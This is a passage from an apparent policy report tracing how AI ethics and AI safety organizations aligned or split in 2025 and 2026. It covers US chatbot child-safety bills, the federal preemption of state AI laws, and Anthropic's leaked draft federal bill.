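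Industry groups also spent more on lobbying. The Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, compared with $94,000 for Common Sense Media and $1,500 for Tech Oversight California. These totals cover all the bills each group worked on, not just chatbot bills.

Padilla argued that a bill protects nobody unless the governor signs it. Two people told Lima-Strong that legislators had consulted Newsom's office on the amendments, which makes his defense more credible. But it does not resolve the complaint about audits, since nobody outside the companies will routinely check whether their protocols work.

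### Encode and the coalition for AB 1064

The official list of September 8 has 23 supporters of AB 1064. Most work on children's health, education, online safety or human trafficking. They include Encode, Common Sense Media, pediatricians and the children's group Fairplay. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which focuses on human rights, is the supporter most clearly in the ethics camp. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are not on the list.

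The list omits Tech Oversight California, which Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) quotes as a supporter. It also gives the bill's author as its only source, although Common Sense Media calls itself the sponsor. By late September, nearly 70 organizations wanted Newsom to sign, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025), which names only a few of them. A safety organization could have been among the others, but no position from one is recorded, and Encode is a bridging organization. AB 1064 is therefore not a case of alignment by the standard used for the other laws.

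The campaign still connected Encode to many groups outside AI policy. Later that month, at least seven of the 23 listed supporters, including Encode, also signed Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), which supported a law on catastrophic risk.

### The GUARD Act

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had written the 2023 licensing framework, introduced a stricter federal bill. The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18, whatever safeguards a company had. All chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves or others. They would also have to verify every user's age, according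 to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Would Ban Chatbot 'Companions' For Minors*.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the GUARD Act unanimously on April 30, 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), a release from Hawley's office. Representatives Moore and Foushee led a House version.

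By then, more than 60 organizations supported the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which endorsed it on the day of the vote and noted that it would still let states pass their own protections. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*, also from Hawley's office, names four supporters: RAINN, which works against sexual violence, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the National Parents Union and the conservative Family Research Council. None of the four is an ethics or safety organization. The child-safety group Fairplay praised Hawley's efforts but wanted a stronger definition of an AI companion.

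In late June the bill was still awaiting a full Senate vote. The House passed a separate package of online child-safety measures on June 29, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Law360 reported in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* that a Senate committee then advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and that several senators called the House package "toothless".

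### A ballot measure and a second attempt in California

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots and children. The partnership was surprising because Common Sense Media had cited Adam Raine's death in its campaign for AB 1064. The measure covered age checks, risk assessments, privacy and audits. In March, child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organizations attacked it in an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, a state advocacy group, complained of loopholes and limits on enforcement. Common Sense Media and OpenAI then halted the effort.

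Much of the measure's framework survived in SB 1119, which Padilla wrote with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, and in a parallel bill, AB 2023. Under the June 25 version of SB 1119, a 14-year-old's chatbot would by default delete each conversation within 48 hours. It would end each conversation after an hour and block further use after two hours in a day. If the teenager's account was linked to a parent's and showed a substantial risk of serious harm, the company would have to notify the parent within 12 hours.

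SB 1119 also restored the outside audits that SB 243 had lost and let injured children sue for actual and punitive damages. It required companies to assess the risks and reasonably reduce them, whereas AB 1064 would have required proof that a chatbot could not cause harm. The harms companies had to consider included unlawful discrimination, which gave ethics groups a reason for support that the 2025 bills had lacked.

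Encode and Children Now supported SB 1119 but wanted it stronger. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also supported it, and asked for bans on training with children's conversations and on design features that simulate intimacy. Oakland Privacy would support it only if legislators extended it to users of all ages and made the audits less frequent. Of the supporters whose views committee staff described, Encode was the closest to the safety camp. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 in May. The Assembly amended it twice in August and passed it on August 31, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Its authors, who called it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, announced that night that it was going to Newsom.

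*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. California's AB 1064 took its definition partly from a 2025 New York law, and New York legislators then based a 2026 bill on AB 1064. Utah's HB 286 combined child protection with duties on frontier developers, which California had handled in separate bills. Companies also worked on the drafts, and *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that they were seeking wording that would exempt some of their main products.

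### Age checks and free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had also opposed AB 2930, was the clearest opponent from the ethics camp. It argued that SB 243 regulated speech based on its content. Courts usually apply "strict scrutiny" to such laws, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. EFF accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling interest but thought the required "protocol" was too vague. It also objected to a ban on rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which would also have applied to adults. The staff summary of the final text does not include that ban, so the amendments may have resolved this objection, but EFF stayed on the list of opponents.

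EFF warned that the GUARD Act might lead cautious companies to stop teenagers from using chatbots for homework or even asking a search engine a question. It also objected that the bill treats a 17-year-old like a seven-year-old. The age checks would apply to adults too, so a 40-year-old who wanted help with a tax form would first have to prove her age. Ashkhen Kazaryan of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, quoted by the journalist Miranda Nazzaro, said that requiring government ID or an equivalent would burden every adult's speech.

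Industry and its allies also made some of these arguments. In CCIA's *Floor Alert* (2025), trade groups opposing AB 1064 cited *Brown v. EMA*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that some companions can tutor or coach children, and that a ban leaves parents no say. EFF also opposed the rival CHATBOT Act in Congress, and Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, accused the bill of overriding families' choices.

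California's committee staff replied in 2026 that the First Amendment protects people, not machines. They argued that a programmer who writes a fixed message is speaking through the software, but nobody chooses the words that a language model generates. The staff relied on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that protection may weaken as an AI system acts more independently. They also cited the judge in the Setzer case, who had rejected Character.AI's free-speech defense. They added that an adult could be sued or prosecuted for telling a child most of what SB 1119 forbids chatbots to say.

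This reply is stronger on companies' right to speak than on users' right to receive information. Sunstein himself accepts that restricting an AI system's speech can violate people's rights. The Florida ruling came early in a case that later settled, so it leaves the constitutional question open. SB 1119's narrower bans address part of the objection, but its time limits also apply to harmless conversations.

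A 2025 California law, AB 1043, created a less intrusive way to check ages. A parent who sets up a child's device can enter the child's age, and from 2027 the device will send apps only the user's age bracket. SB 1119 would rely on that signal, so adults would not have to show ID to the chatbot company. The method depends on parents setting up the device correctly, and it fails if a child borrows an adult's phone.

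The dispute was mainly among ethics groups and groups close to them. EFF opposed SB 243 while CITED supported it, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted SB 1119 to go further. No safety organization took a recorded position for or against these bills, so they did not split the ethics and safety camps.

### A shared goal or new allies?

Victims are easier to identify in child safety than in either camp's usual subjects. The chatbot lawsuits gave legislators a child's name and often the chatbot's messages. By contrast, job applicants rejected by biased software rarely find out why, and no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe.

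Responsibility was also easier to assign. In Brussels, lobbyists had argued for years about whether the developer of a model or the business that adapted it should be responsible for its faults. But Character.AI and OpenAI themselves ran the chatbots named in these lawsuits. They also showed that they could change their chatbots when Character.AI barred users under 18 in October 2025 and OpenAI introduced parental controls.

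Parents then became the best-known advocates. Adam Raine's parents and 153 others who had lost children after social media or AI use asked Newsom to sign two child-safety bills, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom* (2025). New York parents made similar arguments for the RAISE Act that winter.

Encode's explanation supports the idea of a shared goal. Adam Billen, its head of public policy, said of AB 1064 that AI "could become far more dangerous for children than social media ever was". Encode was still asking for a stronger SB 1119 in July 2026, nine months after Newsom had signed its frontier bill, SB 53. If Encode had only wanted partners for that bill, it could have stopped by then.

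The alliance also helped Encode, because children's suicides helped make SB 53, a catastrophic-risk bill, feel urgent. Three days after the AB 1064 release, Billen testified for SB 53 and again compared AI with unregulated social media. At the same hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a legislator asked Senator Wiener what the worst outcome might be. He listed weapons and attacks on the power grid, then mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves, though he conceded that SB 53 might not cover such cases.

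The Future of Life Institute took up the issue later. In March 2026 it agreed to help Florida's agencies train crisis counselors and collect reports of harm from chatbots. *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner* (Hardin, 2026) presents this effort as a response to growing psychological and social harms. In July the Institute published a model state bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). The Institute says it did so because AI is becoming a source of advice and emotional support for children before states have set basic safety standards.

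Drafting a bill and training counselors take more work than signing a letter, so the Institute's interest looks genuine. But it also stood to gain from laws protecting children. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies for safety tests before release, independent audits, public incident records and whistleblower protections, much the same measures safety groups had wanted from frontier developers. If states first require these measures to protect children, safety groups will find it easier to ask for them elsewhere. The Institute does not mention this advantage in its published reasons, so how much it mattered is a guess.

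## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

As states adopted laws on frontier AI, discrimination and chatbots in 2025 and 2026, Congress repeatedly considered blocking these laws through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Preemption threatened laws that mattered to both ethics and safety groups. More than 250 organizations signed the largest joint letter against it, about five times as many as had supported SB 53.

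### What the 2025 moratorium would have done to two laws

On May 14, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to a letter from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (*The Leadership Conference Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate Opposing Ban*).

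Suppose an employer in Denver was screening applicants with software that rejected older people more often. Colorado's AI Act, due to take effect in 2026, would have required the employer to assess the software for discrimination. If the moratorium had become law that July, the Act would have remained in place, but Colorado could not have enforced it until 2035. Rejected applicants might still have sued under ordinary discrimination law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) interprets the moratorium as exempting laws that are not specific to AI. The Leadership Conference was less sure and warned that the moratorium could also hamper enforcement of general civil-rights law.

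The moratorium would also have blocked enforcement of New York's RAISE Act, which legislators passed in June 2025. If a developer had released a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the state's attorney general could not have sought a fine, because the moratorium covered models as well as the systems built on them. Congress offered no federal rule to replace either law, so ethics and safety groups would both have lost state protections without getting anything in return.

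### From the House bill to the 99 to 1 vote

The House passed the budget bill on May 22. On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, so states would have to choose between regulating AI and receiving the money.

A week later, more than 50 civil-rights organizations asked senators to remove the provision, as Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) reported. They wrote that edits could not fix it. Besides the Colorado Act, they named laws that had little to do with frontier models, such as testing and accuracy rules for face recognition in Colorado, Washington and Virginia, and disclosure rules for AI in political advertisements in Alabama, Colorado and New Mexico.

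A broader coalition led by the advocacy group Demand Progress wrote to the Senate on June 25. Its letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), called the broadband condition "budgetary blackmail" and said no version of the moratorium was acceptable.

The Senate removed the preemption provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. The nonprofits' letters probably helped, but Axios also reported a backlash from both Republican-led and Democratic-led states, and nobody can isolate the letters' effect. The vote didn't show that 99 senators opposed preemption in every form, and some Republicans in Congress were trying again within five months.

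### Who signed the joint letters

Demand Progress had begun in May with a letter to the House, which more than 140 others signed, according to its *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. The table gives examples from that letter and five later ones.

| Letter | Ethics organizations | Unions | Child-safety and parents' groups | Safety organizations | Bridging organizations |
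|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the House, May 2025 | DAIR, Center for Democracy and Technology, EPIC | SEIU, American Federation of Teachers | Common Sense Media, Children Now | None identified | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Civil-rights letter, June 12, 2025 | The Leadership Conference, EFF, EPIC | SEIU, Communications Workers of America | ConnectSafely | None identified | Economic Security Project Action |
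| To the Senate, June 25, 2025 | DAIR, Center for Democracy and Technology, EPIC | SEIU, American Federation of Teachers | Common Sense Media, Children Now | None identified | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| On the defense bill, November 2025 | AI Now, DAIR, EPIC | SAG-AFTRA, SEIU | Common Sense Media, Fairplay | The Alliance for Secure AI | Encode |
| On the Great American AI Act, June 2026 | AI Now, Access Now, TechEquity | SEIU, Writers Guild of America West | Common Sense Media, ParentsTogether Action | The Alliance for Secure AI | Economic Security California Action |
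| Civil-rights letter, July 2026 | The Leadership Conference, Center for Democracy and Technology | AFL-CIO, AFSCME | None identified | None identified | Americans for Responsible Innovation |

By the standard used for the other laws, the two camps aligned on the letters of November 2025 and June 2026, though the Alliance for Secure AI was the only organization on the safety side in both cases. Whether they aligned on the earlier letters depends on how Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, is classified. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) places it among groups focused on AI safety. ARI has also signed letters on workers' rights and racial discrimination, so it fits the bridging category better.

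The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety signed none of the six, but that isn't evidence of their views on preemption. ARI is missing from the November 2025 and June 2026 lists, although it published letters from state lawmakers against preemption in both fights. AI Now is missing from the first three lists but appears on the next two.

The text of the May letter, preserved in NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), helps explain how so many groups could sign it. Most of it concerns hiring, housing, health care, deepfakes and children, but one sentence ranges from rental prices and civil-rights violations to cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. The groups did not have to rank these harms to agree that states should be free to address them. Demand Progress reused most of the wording in June and November.

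Other groups preferred to write in their own terms. The union federation AFL-CIO focused on workers in its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*. The digital-rights group EFF signed the June civil-rights letter but none of the Demand Progress letters, and sent Congress its own objection that autumn. EFF had opposed several state AI bills but still wanted states to have the power to pass AI laws. The signatories of the June letter acknowledged that they were still debating many of those state bills.

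### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. President Trump wrote on November 18 that state overregulation was threatening growth and called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). MacKenzie reported in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* that more than 290 state lawmakers objected. Demand Progress announced the largest of the joint letters the same week in *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). The defense bill's final text, released on December 7, left preemption out.

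By then a draft executive order had leaked. According to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the draft said SB 53 rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk and blamed a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for laws such as those in California and Colorado. It thus attacked both a frontier law and a discrimination law. The draft also called for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Duball in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

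Trump signed an order on December 11 directing the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would preempt state laws in conflict with the administration's AI policy, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order left every state AI law in place, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. The federal government could still ask courts to strike down state laws, and the Justice Department later sought to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

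The White House released its legislative outline in March 2026. The forty organizations behind the letter on workers published by the Economic Policy Institute responded that the outline would severely limit the states. They asked for a federal "floor, not a ceiling", meaning that Congress would set minimum requirements and states could add to them.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It was the most developed preemption proposal and the first to include substantial federal rules. The draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office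 that evaluates AI models, would license independent auditors.

In exchange, for three years states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still enforce laws on the use or deployment of AI. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. The draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

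| Proposal | State discrimination laws | State frontier laws | State chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Unenforceable for ten years if specific to AI | Unenforceable for ten years | Unenforceable for ten years if specific to AI |
| Senate version, June 2025 | Enforceable if the state gave up broadband money | Enforceable if the state gave up broadband money | Enforceable if the state gave up broadband money |
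| Executive order, December 2025 | In force unless a court strikes them down | In force unless a court strikes them down | In force unless a court strikes them down |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on use survive; rules on development do not | Federal rules replace them for three years | Uncertain if compliance requires retraining a model |

Opponents of preemption disputed the distinction between regulating AI development and regulating deployment. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), more than 130 groups argued that companies can prevent dangerous behavior only by changing how they train a model. For example, a state law forbidding chatbots to walk users through building a bioweapon would appear to regulate deployment, but a company would have to change how it develops the model to comply. The groups made the same point about software that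 denies loans based on race, and noted that critics of California's AB 1064 had already complained that the bill would force companies to retrain their models.

Bullock, whose research concerns catastrophic AI risk, reached a similar conclusion from case law. The Supreme Court had held that federal law displaced California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely raised pigs, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred states from doing. A court could treat a chatbot law the same way if companies could comply only by altering training. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's AB 2013 on training data, and Colorado's rewritten automated-decision law.

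The Colorado example is debatable, because most of that law's duties fall on companies that use the technology. The word "specifically" and an exemption for activities after deployment would also protect some laws. But uncertainty about which laws had survived would favor the companies. The Demand Progress signatories pointed out that a state attorney general with a small budget might not risk years of litigation to find out.

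### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argued that AI systems operate across state lines and that states were creating overlapping and conflicting rules. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* uses this argument to support a temporary, targeted law. In January 2026, the group signed a letter led by the free-market organization Americans for Prosperity (2026). The signatories said a temporary federal framework would promote innovation and competition while Congress worked on a lasting one.

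The groups behind the June 2026 letter replied that states had passed few AI laws and had deliberately harmonized them. That is largely true of frontier AI laws, since New York and Illinois borrowed from SB 53. The argument is weaker for chatbots, since states were considering nearly 100 bills on them.

Bullock's better argument for federal action concerned capacity. Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed rules against this. CAISI could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke a bad auditor's license. Bullock also noted that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and that the draft would let the US Commerce Department set a minimum quality for frameworks. He conceded that the benefit depends on a department whose secretary, Howard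 Lutnick, had shown skepticism about AI safety.

Congress could do all of this without preempting state laws. It could create the auditing system and let Illinois keep its own law, as the Demand Progress signatories wanted. The obstacle is political, because Obernolte's support was conditional on preemption. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He was most concerned that it would prevent future state laws while models were becoming more dangerous.

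### Would either camp give up the other's laws?

In December 2025, several people on the safety side, including the AI scientist Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, had already signed Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter from whistleblower groups. The signatories wanted a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers, long a priority for safety advocates. But they opposed any deal that exchanged it for preemption, partly because a right to report violations would do little for employees if Congress had removed the laws being violated. The state laws they defended included rules on transparency in employment and housing decisions and limits on biometric surveillance.

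In June 2026, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Great American AI Act's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption clause, according to Roll Call. He said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" and cited state laws on child safety and consumer protection. His statement did not mention discrimination laws, but two weeks later his organization signed the joint letter, which raised concerns about biased hiring and lending.

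The safety camp might accept a narrower deal. Bullock wrote that an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would probably support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only state frontier laws. No safety organization had formally made that offer, but his prediction is plausible because the safety camp would exchange its own state laws for stronger federal ones, and the deal would leave discrimination laws untouched.

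Civil-rights groups have been less willing to bargain. In its July letter to House Democrats, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) also asked for "the exclusion of any preemption language". Read literally, this rules out preempting even the frontier laws, which few civil-rights groups had worked on. ARI signed that letter too. In June, AI Now, Access Now, TechEquity and their co-signatories were slightly more open to preemption. They wrote that Congress should not displace state laws until it offered far stronger protections in each area, which implies that they might accept preemption if it did.

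A narrow deal on frontier AI is therefore the most likely way to divide the coalition. The civil-rights groups would lose few of the state protections they care about, but they would have to accept a precedent for preempting state law and trust a court to read the preemption clause narrowly.

Child safety did not visibly divide the groups. The House draft contained no protections for children, and a spokesperson for Obernolte said he intended to pass them separately. Senator Marsha Blackburn offered a rival framework with strict child safeguards. Common Sense Media and ParentsTogether Action still signed the June letter against the House draft. In May, Tech Oversight (2026) had warned that preemption could threaten state Kids Code laws and a Massachusetts law against deepfake revenge pornography. The promise of later legislation evidently did not satisfy these groups, but Bullock thought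 they too might change their minds if the preemption clause clearly exempted child-safety laws.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators discussed a stronger federal standard. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. This offered safety organizations a better trade for preemption than the House draft did, since California and New York had both failed to enact a power to stop the release of a dangerous model. But the senators disagreed about how far to go, according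 to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026).

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. These criteria resemble SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which that law uses to decide what companies must disclose. Anthropic's draft also used them to decide when the government could act.

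Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. They would not need a license, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Much of the problem that Bullock had identified in Illinois would remain under these terms.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that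 circulating a bill shows Congress what a company would settle for.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The scope of that clause would decide whether discrimination and chatbot laws survived along with the frontier rules. By early December Congress had passed no preemption law, and New York was registering developers under the RAISE Act before it took effect in January.

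## What explains the alliances and the splits

The table compares the main fights. "Both camps" means at least one AI ethics organization and one AI safety organization backed the same text.

| Fight | Rules apply to | Harms named | Who backed the same text | Silent or opposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model rules, 2022–23 | Models | Bias, extremism, self-harm, privacy | Both camps: EDRi and seven other rights groups; Future of Life Institute | Industry opposed | Law, strictest for the largest models |
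| EU surveillance and policing bans | Uses | Surveillance, discrimination | Both camps, once: EDRi, Access Now; Future of Life Institute | Safety groups absent from seven other letters | Partial bans |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Models | Weapons, loss of control, discrimination | Ethics groups, to restore discrimination | Safety groups silent | Discrimination not on the compulsory list |
| US licensing outline, 2023 | Models and uses | Catastrophe, discrimination | Future of Life Institute, for a similar system | Some ethics researchers critical | No law |
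| California SB 1047, 2024 | Models | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage | Safety groups; at most Accountable Tech from the ethics side | AI Now, DAIR not listed | Veto |
| California AB 2930, 2024 | Uses | Discrimination | Ethics groups, including TechEquity | Safety groups silent; EFF, ACLU California Action opposed | Died in the Senate |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Models | Over 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Both camps: TechEquity Action, Oakland Privacy; Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research | AI Now, DAIR, EFF not listed | Law |
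| New York and Illinois frontier laws | Models | Mass casualties | No clear case of both camps | Business groups opposed | Law in both states |
| Colorado AI Act | Uses | Discrimination | EPIC defended it | Safety groups' view unknown | Mostly repealed |
| California chatbot bills, 2025 | Uses | Self-harm, sexual content | Center for AI and Digital Policy, for AB 1064 | Safety groups silent; EFF opposed SB 243 | One law, one veto |
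| Federal preemption, 2025–26 | State AI laws | Many kinds | Both camps, twice: AI Now and others; Alliance for Secure AI | Future of Life Institute not on the letters | No preemption law by early December 2026 |

Ethics and safety groups clearly aligned in four of these fights. No fight had an ethics organization and a safety organization on record on opposite sides. The question is therefore why groups signed together on some laws and stayed away from each other's bills on the rest.

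### Shared texts, parallel campaigns and dismissal

A shared text is the best evidence of an alliance. Separate statements supporting the same position are weaker evidence, because groups can want the same result without having to agree on why. In November 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, Amnesty and others issued separate statements attacking the plan to replace the EU's model rules with codes of conduct.

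In California the following year, the camps mostly left each other's bills alone. Their silence is not evidence of either support or disapproval.

Open dismissal of existential risk was common in 2023 but seldom took the form of lobbying. *Big bang, low bar*, which argues that the risk deserves attention, responds to a Nature editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about it unconstructive. It also cites a Washington Post article in which critics compared the subject to religion.

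Such criticism reached the fight over SB 1047 indirectly. In an August 2024 letter against the bill, House Science Committee Democrats cited Emily Bender's testimony to Congress as contradicting many of the bill's assumptions. Bender had testified in October 2023, four months before Senator Wiener introduced the bill. The letter shows that politicians can use an ethics scholar's words against a safety bill whether or not the scholar lobbies against it. It isn't evidence that any ethics organization opposed SB 1047.

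### Broad and narrow definitions of harm

A text that mentions many harms gives more groups a reason to sign. The best example is the preemption letters, which raised concerns ranging from hiring to biological weapons.

SB 53 fits this explanation least well, because it deals only with catastrophic risk yet had the best-documented support from both camps of any frontier bill. Legislators heard a much broader case for it. In their analysis, staff of the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed bias, deepfakes, privacy violations and lost jobs among the risks of frontier models and noted that these had already had effects, while they described loss of control as still a matter of scientific debate. SB 53 does little about bias or jobs, but a group worried about them could still see it as a first step towards making developers disclose more.

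SB 1047's sponsors also tried to broaden their appeal. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told KQED that supporters did not need to find "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible. But the other risks he cited, biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, were still large-scale disasters. The coalition behind AB 2930 was concerned with automated tools that, it wrote in a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, had shaped access to housing, jobs and credit long before generative AI. Calvin's broader case for SB 1047 did little to address that concern.

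### Models and uses

Of the two California bills of 2024, safety groups backed the one regulating AI models and ethics groups backed the one regulating uses of AI. This closely fits a division over whether to regulate models or uses, but differences in expertise could also explain it.

The October 2022 letter in Brussels is the hardest case for this explanation, because in it eight digital-rights groups asked for rules on models. AI Now and DAIR did the same six months later, and TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy went on to support SB 53. Safety groups have backed limits on particular uses less often than these groups have backed rules on models. Their clearest endorsement of such limits is still the Future of Life Institute's signature on the November 2021 statement about surveillance and policing.

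A plausible reason for the imbalance is that a rule on models may help an ethics group's work on hiring or lending, but a ban on predictive policing does nothing to prevent a biological attack. Safety groups may have seen little reason to spend time on such a ban, even if they had no objection to it.

The demand to regulate uses instead of models came mainly from outside the ethics groups. Fortune (2024) reported that SB 1047's opponents objected to its focus on models because developers feared liability for what their customers did. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI entrepreneur, told the magazine that there were sensible proposals for regulation but that SB 1047 wasn't one of them. France, Germany and Italy had used a similar argument against the EU's rules on models. Ethics groups in Brussels had argued the opposite, so a general dislike of regulating models probably doesn't explain their absence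 from SB 1047.

### Money and distrust

Distrust of funders is most convincing as an explanation for Washington in 2023, when Deborah Raji and others criticized the influence of Open Philanthropy's network. It is least convincing for SB 53, because the bill's supporters included both the Future of Life Institute and the Omidyar Network, which funds ethics groups, and Raji had contributed to the policy report behind it.

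One difference between the two California frontier bills does support this explanation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organization got much of its early money from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored SB 1047 but is not listed as a co-sponsor of SB 53. Perhaps its absence made SB 53 easier for ethics groups to support. However, no group is on record giving that reason, and the Future of Life Institute supported both bills without visibly driving anyone away from SB 53.

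### Bridging organizations and the people between the camps

Sponsors that bridge ethics and safety groups can evidently help, but they are not always enough. The best evidence of their importance is SB 53, which Encode and Economic Security California Action co-sponsored, and for which supporters' letters adapted one policy argument to different audiences. SB 1047 is the strongest counterexample, since the same two groups co-sponsored it with a third. *SB 1047 our side of the story*, an account from the safety side, credits the three sponsors with much of the bill's detail and support, but they did not bring in a clear ethics organization.

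Research on co-authorship suggests why the camps might need an intermediary. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, then mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. They could connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were assigned at random.

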